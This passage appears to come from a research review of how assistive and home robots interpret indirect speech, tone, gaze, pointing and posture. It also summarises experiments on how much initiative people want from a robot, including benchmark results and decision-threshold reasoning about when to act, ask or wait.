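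Participants used direct commands mainly for clarity. Two said that risky tasks call for unambiguous instructions, while complex but low-risk work and close collaboration benefit from indirect speech. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, which fits the decision models. But this advice is for speakers, and the participants were mostly students at a table with time to choose their words, whereas someone losing their balance may only manage to say "oh".

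A robot should also need much less certainty to act on an indirect cue to stop than on an indirect cue to start. In one exchange, a participant began directing a block into place and then said "Oh, actually. Wait." The robot that understood indirect speech stopped halfway. If a needed stop does 50 units of good and a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a stop is needed exceeds about 0.02. It should therefore treat almost any muttered doubt as a reason to pause, unless it is supporting someone's weight.

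### Vague requests to current robots

More recent tests replace the hidden operator with an AI model, and most of them examine requests that are vague about which object the person means. At home, a glance may show what "that thing" refers to, but a robot must often work it out from earlier words and actions. In an early example, *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), a simulated person takes fruit from the fridge, puts it on the worktop and says "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" The person is about to slice the fruit, so the right object is the knife. The learning systems tested at the time succeeded in under 20% of new episodes. The person needs help in every episode, so a robot never has to consider doing nothing.

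Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, made 2,700 household instructions vaguer in stages, for example by replacing "the potato" with "the heated one". A standard planning method using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 57.7% of the tasks when given only a clear instruction. Its success rate fell to 46.9% when a conversation preceded the instruction, and to about 22% when nearly all the references were also vague. Most of the added failures occurred because the planner missed the object the person meant. But vagueness also made it worse at carrying out the steps. Even when it identified the right object, it failed about 52% of the time with the vaguest references, compared with 39% with clear ones. Jiang and colleagues tested mainly small models that could run on a robot, and these are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the best current models.

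*RoboIRGBench* (Akelijiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that convert camera images and instructions into arm movements. For instance, a robot might be told "the red cubes are my favorite" and then "put one of them into the bin". With explicit instructions, the best model succeeded in 46% of trials on average. Its success rate fell to 30% when it had to recover the target from an earlier sentence, and to 17% when it also had to reason, such as by finding a cube whose colour was not in a pair mentioned earlier. The gap also appeared on a real robot arm, which sometimes chose the wrong object or fumbled the movement.

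Both benchmarks suggest that spelling out the request before moving helps. Jiang and colleagues had the model rewrite the instruction clearly before planning, which raised Llama's success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points. In RoboIRGBench, a system in which a separate vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) wrote out intermediate goals dropped only from 37.0% to 36.2% on simple references. Using a stronger vision-language model did not eliminate the failures on harder references. A written interpretation would also be useful in a home because the robot could say it aloud as a question before acting.

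Both benchmarks include remarks that are not requests. In one REI-Bench conversation, the person wonders aloud about adding cabbage or apple slices to sandwiches, and the robot is not supposed to act on this. The remark about favourite red cubes is not a request either. But an instruction always follows, so these remarks test whether a robot confuses one object with another. Neither benchmark measures how often a robot wrongly acts on the remark itself, for example by fetching the cabbage as soon as someone mentions it.

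### Hints, and remarks that only sound like hints

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can recognise "It's cold in here" as a request. Each of their 102 questions pairs a picture of a scene with a line of dialogue and gives four options for the speaker's purpose. Gemini 3 answered 93% of the 45 English questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 82%, a difference of five answers.

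In English, these two models averaged 93% on conventional requests and 100% on hints that mention what the speaker wants, but only 70% on the vaguest hints. Many hints that a home robot hears will be this vague, because people who are cold, tired or in pain often say how they feel but not what would help. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark has too few questions for the exact percentages to mean much.

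Kim and colleagues also shuffled the pictures so that each line of dialogue came with an unrelated scene. Gemini 3's score in English fell from 93% to 80%, still far above the 25% it would get by guessing. They reasonably take the drop as evidence that models need the picture, but the 80% suggests that the model can work out most of the answers from the words and answer options alone. A home robot has no list of options and must use its surroundings to tell a complaint from a request.

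Every question in this benchmark contains a request, so none tests whether a model can recognise a remark that calls for no action. Kim and colleagues describe over-interpretation, in which a model finds a hidden meaning that the speaker did not intend, but only as one type of wrong answer. Suppose the people in a household mention the temperature 20 times a week and want something done about it five times. A robot that treated every remark as a request would recognise all five real requests but also intervene 15 times when nobody wanted it to. The probability p that an average remark is a request is 0.25, so if the values are like those for fetching a glass, the robot should ask before acting.

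None of the experiments and benchmarks described here counts such errors. They show that people often make requests indirectly and that good models recognise many of these requests when they are present, but they do not establish how often a robot should act on a hint.

### Indirectness in Korean and English

The language and the household also affect what counts as a hint. Kim and colleagues wrote 57 of their questions in Korean, around Korean scenes. Gemini 3 scored 88% on these and GPT-5.2 78%, slightly below their English results. Smaller general models dropped much more, and one version of Qwen3 fell from 76% to 52%. The average across all the models dropped sharply in English only at the vaguest level, but in Korean it had already fallen from 77% to 58% for hints that mentioned what the speaker wanted.

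The Korean questions are not translations of the English ones, so some of the gap may exist because they are harder. But the errors suggest that culture matters too. Models missed requests that depended on Korean food, collectivist norms, differences between generations, and words that imitate sounds or movements. Most errors came from taking a hint as a plain statement. A robot that made the same error would miss needs rather than intervene too often.

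Training on Korean does not fully solve the problem. Among the commercial models, the Korean model HyperCLOVA got 76% of the vaguest Korean hints right, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged 75%. These results give little support to Kim and colleagues' argument that training on Korean helps a model stay accurate as hints become vaguer.

The social meaning of directness also varies between languages. In English, an indirect request is often polite because it gives the listener room to refuse. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that politeness in Korean and Japanese depends more on rank, age and the relationship between the speakers, so a direct order with the right honorifics can be polite. A robot should not assume that a blunt speaker is impatient, or that a person who hints would welcome the chance to say no.

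### Tone of voice

Tone can change what the same words mean. "I'm fine" may be a cheerful refusal or a reluctant one, and "Can you stop?" may be a mild request or a cry of pain. HandMeThat, REI-Bench and *Read the Room, Read the Image* all supply the person's words as text, so their scores don't measure whether a model can recognize these differences in tone.

In the decision models, tone is evidence about p. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that someone wants a glass, and then hears a tone that is three times as common among people who want help as among those who do not. The probability rises to about 0.56, which is high enough to justify fetching the glass without asking but far too low to justify taking the person's arm. Tone can also reveal urgency, which lowers the action threshold.

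A reluctant tone can help a robot judge whether a person who says yes means it. For the person who says yes to unwanted help half the time, the threshold for asking to take their arm would fall from 0.85 to 0.55 if the robot could recognise four out of five of those reluctant answers and never mistook a willing yes for a reluctant one. Recognising sarcasm also matters, because a robot that rearranges the glasses and records a sarcastic "oh, brilliant" as thanks will rearrange them again.

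Loudness is hard to interpret because people also change how they speak when a robot fails. Participants with Zhang's literal robot often thought it had misheard them, and they repeated their requests slowly, word by word. A 2021 study by Kontogiorgos and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that people speak more loudly and stress their vowels when a robot makes an error. So if someone raises their voice just after a robot makes a mistake, they are most likely correcting it. The robot should stop and check what they meant before treating the loudness as a sign of an emergency.

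The robot also needs to know how the person normally sounds. A hoarse or strained voice is not in itself a sign of distress in someone who always sounds that way, even if it would be in someone else. A person with Parkinson's disease may speak quietly and flatly even when they urgently need help, so a robot that waits for an alarmed tone could fail to help them after a fall.

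## Tests of robots that read gaze, pointing and posture

If the person with wet hands says nothing, a robot has to rely on where their head, eyes and hands point and on how their body moves. Several groups tested robots on such cues in 2025 and 2026, mostly with people who already had a particular object in mind. Those tests measure how often a robot picks the object that a person means. Far fewer tests address whether someone who looks at a cup wants anybody to move it.

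### From camera images to a chosen object

At Seoul National University, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIROBOTHOME*, fitted a furnished room of 23 square metres with 48 cameras and three robot arms. People in the room wear no sensors. The system turns a look or a pointing gesture into a choice of object in five steps:

1. Software finds each person in each camera's image and marks 133 points on the body, such as the ears, shoulders and fingertips.
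2. A central computer combines the views into a three-dimensional skeleton, about 25 times a second.
3. It draws a ray from the skeleton. A pointing ray follows the upper body and the tip of the index finger. A gaze ray follows the head and torso, not the eyes.
4. It picks the candidate object at the smallest angle from the ray.
5. It commits to that object once the choice has stayed the same for half a second.

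The half-second rule stops some passing glances from counting as choices. A longer wait would filter out more but slow the robot.

Eye-tracking glasses measure gaze direction more precisely than room cameras, but the person has to put them on and keep them on. Small cameras in the frame record the wearer's eyes, and software marks the gaze as a point in the video from a forward-facing camera. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, measured an error of about 0.6° with one pair, compared with a median of 7.1° for gaze in the camera room. For an object three metres away, those errors are about 3 cm and 37 cm. At that distance, the glasses could distinguish a fork from the spoon beside it, while the room cameras might confuse a cup with the kettle.

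### Pointing, gaze and the position of the cameras

To test the camera room, Lee and colleagues had five people make ten wordless requests each. They followed a script that specified which of three objects to indicate, then which of three destinations, and whether to look or point each time. The system identified the right target for 49 of 50 pointing gestures but only 36 of 50 looks. In 11 of the 14 gaze failures it chose the wrong target, and in the other three it chose none.

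It got both the object and the destination right in 37 of the 50 trials, and the robot finished the job in 27 trials. The median time from the start signal until the arm was back in place was 35 seconds.

The researchers then processed the same recordings again with fewer cameras.

| Cameras used | Area they covered | Both targets right, of 50 trials | No choice made, of 100 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
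| 38 | Whole room | 37 | 3 |
| 8 | Whole room | 34 | 5 |
| 4 | Whole room | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | Lounge, where people gave many of the cues | 32 | 12 |
| 8 | Table where the robot works | 5 | 88 |

Eight well-placed cameras did nearly as well as 38, but eight around the robot's table were almost useless because they rarely had a good view of the person. With the table cameras, the system committed to a wrong target only once in 100 cues, compared with 11 times with the lounge cameras. A robot that watches only its own hands would therefore mostly miss people's needs, and a better view of people would lead it to take many more right actions but also some more wrong ones.

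### Gaze that completes a spoken request

People often make a request partly in words and partly by looking or pointing. In *EDITH*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot the view from a person's smart glasses. In one task, the person said "Give me this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin" while pointing at three of six muffins packed closely together. In another, the person glanced at a screwdriver while assembling a stand and asked for "that driver". The third task was to sort tumblers into baskets.

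Every 120 video frames, a vision-language model receives the recent video with the person's gaze marked on it and their speech added as captions. It writes an instruction for each request it finds and selects the frame that best shows the target. A second model uses the instruction and the frame to move the arms. Four people ran 48 trials of each task, and the robot completed every part of the request in 48.6% of trials. Systems that had only the words and the robot's own cameras stayed below 7%, as expected when a request is as vague as "this muffin". A robot given a full description of each object succeeded in 38.9% of trials, which suggests that pointing can be clearer to a robot than a careful description when the objects look alike.

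Replacing the view from the person's glasses with the robot's own view cut success on the muffin task by 41.7 percentage points. From the glasses, the fingertip lines up with the intended muffin, but from the robot's side the finger could be pointing at any of several muffins.

Timing also caused errors. When people list several things, their eyes move to the next one before they have finished naming the last, so an older method that used where the person was looking when they said "this" often chose the wrong muffin. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5% when the person kept checking a phone between requests, while EDITH's did not fall. This is useful evidence that a model can ignore irrelevant looks, but the score measured only whether the right muffins arrived, not how often the robot started something because of a look at the phone.

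The HEIR dataset makes it possible to measure how much gaze helps a model separately from how much the wearer's view helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, recorded 17 people in eye-tracking glasses making 1,836 spoken requests in a household setting, while an operator drove the robot remotely. They then tested whether models could work out what each person wanted, adding information in stages. The table shows how often four of these models correctly named the requested object's location.

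| Information added to the spoken request | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 30.5% |
| Robot's cameras | 54.9% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| Robot's cameras and the person's view | 71.1% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, with the centre of the person's view marked | 71.4% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 57.0% |
| The same, with measured gaze marked instead | 77.7% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 58.8% |

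Marking the centre of the view is a good control because people tend to turn their heads towards what they look at, so a system without an eye tracker can guess that they are looking there. Measured gaze improved on this guess by 1.8 to 9.2 points. Adding the person's head camera to the robot's cameras made a larger difference, of 8 to 16 points. A designer would therefore still get much of the benefit from a plain head camera, if the person agreed to wear one.

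Gaze helps most when the robot cannot see the object. In one informal trial, the robot faced away from two dolls, one on a sofa and one on a cabinet, and the participant asked for "the doll". Without gaze information, the model chose the sofa, the correct location, in four of six attempts and the cabinet in two. With gaze information, it always chose the sofa.

Identifying the object was not enough to complete most requests. When Zhang and colleagues connected the parts into a complete robot, it fulfilled only five of 27 requests. The requests involved several stages of driving and handling, and errors in one stage carried over into the next. Both people who made the requests had also contributed to the dataset, so the robot might have done worse with strangers.

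HEIR's software waits for a spoken request before it interprets the person's gaze. EDITH's planner can conclude that there is nothing to do, but its test results don't include how often it does so correctly. So neither result shows how well a robot would start work unprompted.

### Why looking at something is weak evidence of wanting it

Fischer-Janzen and colleagues' system would let people with severe physical disabilities command a robot with their gaze. The user chooses a task by resting their eyes on a pictogram stuck to an object, such as a "Drink" sign on a cup. Software then matches the object in the video from the user's glasses with the same object in the robot's camera view. The only test participant was a member of the research team, and no robot arm moved during the test.

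The study did, however, include a condition in which the right response was to do nothing. The wearer turned away from the robot and looked at objects outside its camera's view. The system still sent the robot a selection in 45 of 95 attempts, and in 61 of 98 after the team removed the pictograms from the robot's scene. The abstract reports that the system interpreted selections correctly in up to 97.9% of measurements, but that figure comes from the same run as the 45 mistaken selections and leaves out the attempts in which the system should have sent nothing. The researchers attribute the errors to an image-matching threshold that they had set too low and have since raised.

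People look at many things they do not want, so even a perfect match would show only what the person was looking at. As with the oven mitt, the robot needs to multiply the probability that it has identified the right object by the probability that the person wants it. In the camera room, the system chose the right target in 36 of the 47 cases (77%) where it committed to one from gaze. Suppose the person wants the object in one in twenty of the looks that are long enough to make the system commit. Then p for fetching it is about 0.04, too low even to justify asking about a glass under the earlier example's values. If nine in ten pointing gestures are requests, p after a pointing gesture is about 0.88, and the robot should fetch the glass without asking.

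The figures of one in twenty and nine in ten are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Perfect eye tracking would raise p for a look only from 0.04 to 0.05. Better evidence about whether the person wants anything would help far more, but it has to come from other sources, such as what the person has just said, their routines or the state of the room.

### Shoppers who say nothing

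People who come across a robot in a shop or café have no script to follow, so their behaviour is closer to what a home robot would see. In *Breaking the 15% Barrier*, Yano, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 30-centimetre humanoid at the entrance of a Japanese drugstore for 32 hours over six days, with a hidden operator speaking through it. Of the operator's 2,178 remarks, 334 responded to something a customer did rather than said, most often approaching, watching from a distance or waving.

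Those 334 remarks are the 15% in the title. Most talking robots convert speech to text, send the text to a language model and speak the reply, so they have nothing to respond to until someone talks. Such a robot could not have made these remarks, however good its language model, because the operator was responding to wordless behaviour. The figure describes one operator's habits and does not measure how often customers wanted attention. In 16 cases, the operator made a remark because someone walked past without looking at the robot.

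The researchers then trained a recogniser to detect nine of the behaviours in video. Its errors are easiest to see in its precision, the share of detections that are correct:

| Behaviour | Precision | Share of real cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 99% | 83% |
| Peered into the robot | 89% | 71% |
| Waved | 57% | 62% |
| Pointed | 57% | 67% |
| Walked away | 50% | 83% |

Half of the "walked away" detections and 43% of the pointing detections were false alarms. Yet the recogniser's overall accuracy for pointing rounds to 100%, because people point so rarely that "no" is nearly always the right answer. A home robot that watches for a rare event, such as a fall, could have similarly high accuracy and still be wrong nearly half the times it reacts. The tests also gave the recogniser each person's position in the picture, so these figures leave out errors in finding and following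 people.

A robot that recognises a wave must still choose how to respond. Yano and colleagues had a language model write a remark for each of the 334 moments and compared its purpose with that of the operator's remark. The purposes matched in 49.1% of cases. A system that always greeted people would have matched in 44.0%, the share of the operator's remarks that were greetings or similar courtesies. With so few cases, the sampling error is about five points either way, so the model's advantage over constant greeting may be very small. The model did worst on information and directions about the store, the category most like practical help.

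In all of these cases, the operator had chosen to speak, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would have kept quiet at the right times. That hardly matters for a greeting, but a robot that picked up a customer's bag on equally weak evidence would need a much better test.

### People a robot might approach

The café study in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) includes people who wanted nothing from the robot. For five days, a hidden researcher drove a rubbish barrel on wheels around a university café, deliberately approaching both people who seemed interested and people who seemed busy. In 106 approaches, people threw rubbish away 42 times and showed no interest 64 times. These counts give a base rate of interest, which recordings of successful helping cannot provide, though a more tactful driver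 would probably have met fewer refusals.

The researchers later replayed 30 of the encounters to an automatic system with two parts. A fast detector flags a quick turn of the head, or a person who does not turn even when the robot comes within 1.2 metres. The system then sends a short clip to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only if the detector flags one of these cues. The model describes the person's behaviour and recommends that the robot approach, leave or keep "probing", which means continuing to move in the person's general direction while watching how they respond, so that they can decline by turning away.

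The detector flagged 71 people, of whom 47 were part of an encounter, and missed six others who were. A rule based on distance alone flagged 74, of whom 38 were part of an encounter. The model's recommendation was acceptable in 73% or 74% of the 108 clips that began with a head turn, depending on how the system combined five analyses of each clip. Its descriptions of what people did were right in only 60% of those clips. It could misdescribe a glance and still correctly classify the person as not interested.

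A score of 74% is hard to interpret without a baseline like the one in the drugstore study. A robot that always kept probing might also have scored well, because the expert judge counted probing as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous. The expert had also helped label the original recordings and saw the model's explanation when judging each recommendation. Bu and colleagues do not say how many of the errors were unwanted approaches and how many were missed chances, so readers cannot calculate a rate of false interventions.

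The system also does not produce a p that a robot could compare with an action threshold. When its five analyses disagreed too much, it fell back on probing. One version did this 22 times, and the expert thought probing was right in ten of those cases. The researchers state that this measure of uncertainty is not a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the conclusion is true. Even when the five analyses agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

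### Posture and movement

None of the experiments in this section tests slumping, holding a leg or rising unsteadily, which are among the most important cues for a care robot. The closest test is of a robot arm that moves out of a person's way. The system in the camera room uses the person's last three seconds of movement to generate 32 possible continuations for the next five seconds. If any of them would bring the person within 20 cm of the arm in the next 1.5 seconds, the arm withdraws.

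Lee and colleagues replayed 130 recordings of four people moving around the room. The arm entered the person's path in 31.6% of cases without forecasts and 7.3% with them. It spent 17.3% of its running time withdrawn. Some of those withdrawals must have been unnecessary, but Lee and colleagues did not count them. Because people in a recording cannot react to the arm, the test could not show whether its movements would startle anyone.

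Withdrawing unprompted is easy to justify because a needless withdrawal only delays the robot's work. Supporting someone who rises unsteadily is much harder to justify because the robot moves towards the person, and a false alarm means unwanted contact. The number of false alarms depends mainly on how rarely the person needs support. Suppose someone gets up 40 times a day, and a detector notices 95% of the times they need steadying but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary rises.

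| How often they need steadying | False alarms for each real need | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | About 2 | 0.33 |
| Once a week | About 14 | 0.06 |

The values used earlier for catching a fall gave a threshold of about 0.17, so a robot using the same detector would be justified in catching the frailer person but not the steadier one. It would not be justified in taking either person's arm without asking, which needed a probability of 0.99. These detection rates are invented, and a real detector could easily do worse.

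Slumping and holding a leg are even harder to interpret. Someone who slumps may be asleep, bored, in pain or seriously ill, and someone who puts a hand on their thigh may be about to push themselves up. As with tone of voice, the robot should compare the posture with what is normal for that person.

Some methods are too slow for responding to a fall. Yano and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 6.6 seconds to describe a two-second clip, and a lighter version took 2.5 seconds. The camera room, which tracks only the skeleton, determines that the arm should withdraw about 0.2 seconds after the cameras capture the image. A care robot will probably need a fast detector like this for emergencies and a slower model to interpret less urgent postures.

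### Cues that guide help already under way

A person who has agreed to a robot's help still gives cues about how it should proceed. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, use the term "implicit control" for robots that act autonomously but adjust to these cues. They analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots.

The feeding robot WAFFLE decides when to offer the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, which pick up head movement, chewing and speech, and the robot waits while the user is busy. CRAFTT watches the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, compares them with that person's baseline, and adjusts how fast and how close it approaches. Both systems use unintended signs to choose the timing or manner of an action the person has already accepted, so a misreading usually leads to a badly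 timed bite rather than one the person hadn't agreed to.

People liked not having to signal for every mouthful, and some said they felt in control without giving any command. One CRAFTT user felt able to stop the robot "with my reactions". Their preferences differed, and CRAFTT moved faster for some people and more slowly for others.

Misread cues reduced that feeling. One person found that WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, and some felt they had to stay unnaturally still, although the cues were supposed to need no effort. A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouths, because an explicit signal gave them clearer control. Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control for repetitive or intimate tasks where natural behaviour is obviously linked to what the robot does, and suggest that designers can combine it with an explicit safety override.

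Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments. The others could have fed themselves, so their sense of control may differ from that of someone who depends on the robot to eat. Only one researcher coded the comments for each robot. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence that it suits the intended users.

### Which tests include people who want nothing

The success rates above measure different things. A robot can learn when to leave people alone only from cases where that is the right choice.

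| Study | What began each case | What the researchers assessed | Could doing nothing be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, OmniRobotHome (assistance test) | A scripted look or pointing gesture | Object and destination | No |
| Lee and colleagues, EDITH | A spoken request | Delivery of the right objects | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, HEIR | A spoken request | Object, place, plan and execution | No |
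| Fischer-Janzen and colleagues | A scripted look | Object and task | Yes, when the user faced away |
| Yano and colleagues | A moment when the operator spoke | Purpose of the robot's remark | No |
| Bu and colleagues | An approach by the robot | Whether to approach, leave or probe | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | A feeding session | Users' comments on effort and control | Waiting could be |

Only the café study tests whether ordinary people want a robot's attention, and its robot offered a bin. None of the seven studies tests whether someone at home who looks at an object without speaking wants a robot to move it.

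### People whose movements the systems may misread

None of these papers reports separate error rates for wheelchair users or for people with tremor, low vision or dementia, but how the systems work suggests where they would fail.

Some tremors appear when a person holds out an arm, as pointing requires. If the fingertip is 60 cm from the start of the pointing ray, a sideways movement of 3 cm turns the ray by almost 3°, more than the median pointing error of 2.4° in the camera room. With objects close together, the robot's choice of object might never stay the same for half a second, so the robot would do nothing. Averaging the pointing direction over a longer period could help, but the person would have to hold the arm up for longer.

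Gaze may not show what a person with low vision is attending to. Someone who has lost the centre of their visual field may look slightly to one side of an object to see it, so an accurate eye tracker would select the object next to it. They may also routinely bring their face close to the table or feel along it with their hands. A robot that treats those movements as signs of a search would keep offering to find things the person can find without help.

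For wheelchair users, part of the problem is that cameras may not see their legs well. Even with 38 cameras, 99% of hand joints were visible to at least eight cameras, but only 84% of foot joints were, and a wheelchair under a table would hide more of the legs. A person who cannot turn their head would also rarely trigger the café detector until the robot was within 1.2 metres, because the detector relies on head movement. In the camera room, the gaze ray would follow the direction of their head even when their eyes had moved elsewhere. Eye-tracking glasses avoid that error, but Fischer-Janzen and colleagues note that people who cannot move their heads need a way to align the robot's view with their gaze.

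When a person has dementia, a robot may read their movement correctly but still misjudge their goal. The tests with scripted looks and spoken requests depend on the person having a settled wish and trying to convey it. Someone with dementia may open a drawer and forget why, or look for an object that has been gone for years. A robot that responds by fetching the most likely object could add to the confusion. Pictograms would help only if the person remembers that looking at one starts a task. On a bad day, they may look at the "Drink" sign for a few seconds just because they are trying to work out what it is.

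## Experiments on how much initiative people want from a robot

A robot that reads cues well still has to decide how much to do without being asked. Researchers have tested what people want by keeping the task the same and varying what prompts the robot to start. Their results seem to conflict. People who prepared trays with a robot liked it best when it helped whenever it could. Many parents and children preferred to start things themselves, and people who rated videos of a care robot favoured moderate initiative. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how well each robot could detect what people wanted and in what those people were doing when it stepped in.

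### When the robot already knows the goal

The best result for initiative comes from an experiment in 2016. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people prepare food trays across a table from a PR2, a large robot with two arms. Each person worked with three versions of the robot:

- one moved an object only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?";
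- one stepped in when the next expected step took too long, which it treated as a sign of difficulty;
- one moved an object whenever it could do so without getting in the person's way.

Thirteen people gave their top ranking to the robot that helped whenever it could, and four gave it to the robot that waited for a request. Only one gave it to the robot that waited for signs of difficulty, which 14 people ranked last.

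People finished the trays faster with the robot that helped whenever it could than with the one they had to ask. The first robot carried out an average of 2.2 steps in a task with four objects and 3.0 in a task with six, compared with 1.2 and 1.6 for a robot that waited until its partner had difficulty. But this extra help saved little time, because the robot was much slower than its partner. People seem to have valued the help for more than the time it saved.

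It was less clear whether participants preferred to give up control. Ratings of how helpful, natural and fluent the teamwork felt did not differ significantly between the robot that helped whenever it could and the one that waited for a request. When Baraglia and colleagues asked directly, 12 people wanted the robot to take the initiative and six wanted control, a split that could easily arise by chance.

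The task also made it almost certain that people would welcome help. The robot had the layout of the finished tray, so every object it placed correctly was one less for the person to place. The robot and the person each had their own strip of the table and shared only the middle, where the tray stood. One object started in the robot's strip, so the person could not finish alone. People also had to record each step on a tablet, which gave the robot time to act and gave them something to do while it moved.

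The decision model predicts the same preference. With the values for fetching a glass, acting scores 10, asking 9 and waiting 0 if the probability p that the person wants the help is close to 1. But a robot that sees someone rise unsteadily does not know what the finished task looks like.

Participants gave a low ranking to the robot that waited for signs of difficulty, calling it "lazy" and "hesitant". Waiting for such a sign is useful only if the person might otherwise not want help. These participants always had a use for help, so the robot was withholding something predictably useful. The low ranking is therefore less discouraging than it looks for home robots that rely on indirect cues, many of which are signs of difficulty.

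People also changed their behaviour to suit the robot. Some moved objects out of their own strip so the robot could reach them, and one person worked more slowly to give it time. Baraglia and colleagues recommended that robots always take the initiative where possible, but expected uncertain perception and partial knowledge of the task to prevent this in practice. They therefore favoured a mixture of requests and initiative.

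### When the robot has to guess

In later experiments, the robot's help could be wrong. In a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues, 36 people chose shoes with advice from a robot that had three levels of initiative. The participants found the middle level most helpful for narrowing down their options. Kraus's group later divided that level into notifying and suggesting, which gives a scale of wait, notify, suggest and act.

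Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, tested this scale on 163 people in Germany. Participants watched interactive videos, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot called Kurt helping in a living room. The videos paused at certain moments so that participants could choose a response from a menu. The robot's initiative varied in four of the six scenes. Four groups each saw a robot that used one degree of initiative throughout. A fifth saw an "adaptive" robot, which used the degree the researchers had chosen in advance to suit each scene.

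The table shows how many people asked for the robot's help, accepted its offer or let it carry on.

| Scene | Wait | Notify | Suggest | Act | Adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries to put away | 87% | 97% | 96% | 88% | 93% (suggest) |
| A newspaper the user has not finished | 65% | 41% | 23% | 20% | 54% (wait) |
| The drink the user wanted is out of stock | 74% | 87% | 50% | 63% | 93% (notify) |
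| An empty bottle on the table | 81% | 81% | 77% | 88% | 93% (act) |

Of the people whose robot acted without asking, 88% let it throw away the bottle but only 20% let it clear away the newspaper. This 68-point gap is larger than the gap between any two degrees of initiative within the same scene. So it makes little sense to ask which degree people prefer without specifying the task.

The missing drink resembles the search for the oven mitt, because the robot knew that the person wanted something but not what would satisfy them. When the robot told people that there were alternatives, 87% accepted its help, compared with only half when it proposed a particular drink.

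The adaptive robot had the highest average across the four scenes, at 83%. But in each scene it behaved like one of the other robots, and those robots' figures for the same scenes average 84%. Its advantage came from the researchers knowing which degree of initiative suited each scene. A real robot would have to infer this from the same uncertain cues it uses to estimate p.

The evidence that adapting increases trust is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The adaptive robot scored highest on trust after Kraus and colleagues subtracted each person's general tendency to trust automated systems, but no two robots differed significantly. Before that adjustment, the robot that always made suggestions averaged about 5.4 out of 7 and the adaptive robot about 5.3. Viewers did not rate the adaptive robot as more adaptive than the others. The researchers set out to measure trust in the dialogue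 and how well it matched the robot's behaviour, not trust in the physical act. Someone who likes how a robot offers to clear the table may still not want its arm near a full cup.

Villa, Hervás and Cabañero (2025) showed people videos of SHARA, a socially assistive robot for older people, with levels of initiative ranging from mere presence to full autonomy. People rated higher levels as more useful but also more intrusive. They found intermediate levels most acceptable, particularly when the robot talked with the person.

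A middle level of initiative is a reasonable compromise if the robot must behave the same way everywhere, but an average can hide differences between situations like those in Kraus's videos. A robot that always suggests would ask about every empty bottle and would still bother someone who had only left a newspaper to answer the phone.

### Joining in a task and interrupting one

In the tray experiment, people were already working with the robot when it took the initiative, but at home a robot will often approach someone who is busy with something else. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 families in a laboratory furnished as a home. Family members split up between two rooms, one with a mobile robot and the other with a tablet. The robot connected the rooms by video call for ten families, and filmed and shared 30-second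 clips for the other ten.

Each family spent 20 minutes with a robot that started the calls or recordings itself and 20 minutes with one that left the family to start them. The researchers then counted how many families made certain points in interviews.

| What families said | Video calls (10 families) | Video clips (10 families) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting it themselves gave them more control | 5 | 6 |
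| The robot's initiative was disruptive | 5 | 0 |
| The robot's initiative let them concentrate on what they were doing | 1 | 4 |
| The robot caught moments they would have missed | 0 | 7 |

A zero means only that no family raised the point, but the contrast is still useful. Someone has to answer a call, whereas the robot can film a clip while people carry on. The demands a robot's initiative places on people therefore seem to matter as much as who starts the interaction. A robot that removes an empty bottle without asking may be less disruptive than one that asks first.

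Acting quietly also has drawbacks. Six of the ten families with clips raised privacy concerns, compared with two with calls, and all ten talked about using the robot for monitoring or supervision. People who don't notice a robot's action at the time may object to it later, for example if it tidied away their reading glasses while they were on the phone.

Some of the complaints were probably about timing. The robot approached after 2, 9 and 16 minutes, whatever the family was doing. One mother said of a call, "we were just starting to read the book". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of initiative from that of bad timing. A robot that waited until the family had finished reading might have annoyed fewer people.

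For some actions, however, better timing would not be enough. One boy said that when a person starts a call, you know they are trying to contact you. A call loses some of its value if a robot places it. This objection applies to contact between people and perhaps to gifts, but hardly to chores like taking out the rubbish.

People may not welcome a robot's contributions even when it shares their goal. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs in an escape room to solve four puzzles and find a computer password. A child-sized humanoid robot connected to the language model GPT-4o could look up facts about the room. With half the pairs, the robot passed on scheduled hints but otherwise responded only to remarks that contained its name. With the other half, it responded to everything anyone said and spoke up after 90 seconds without interaction.

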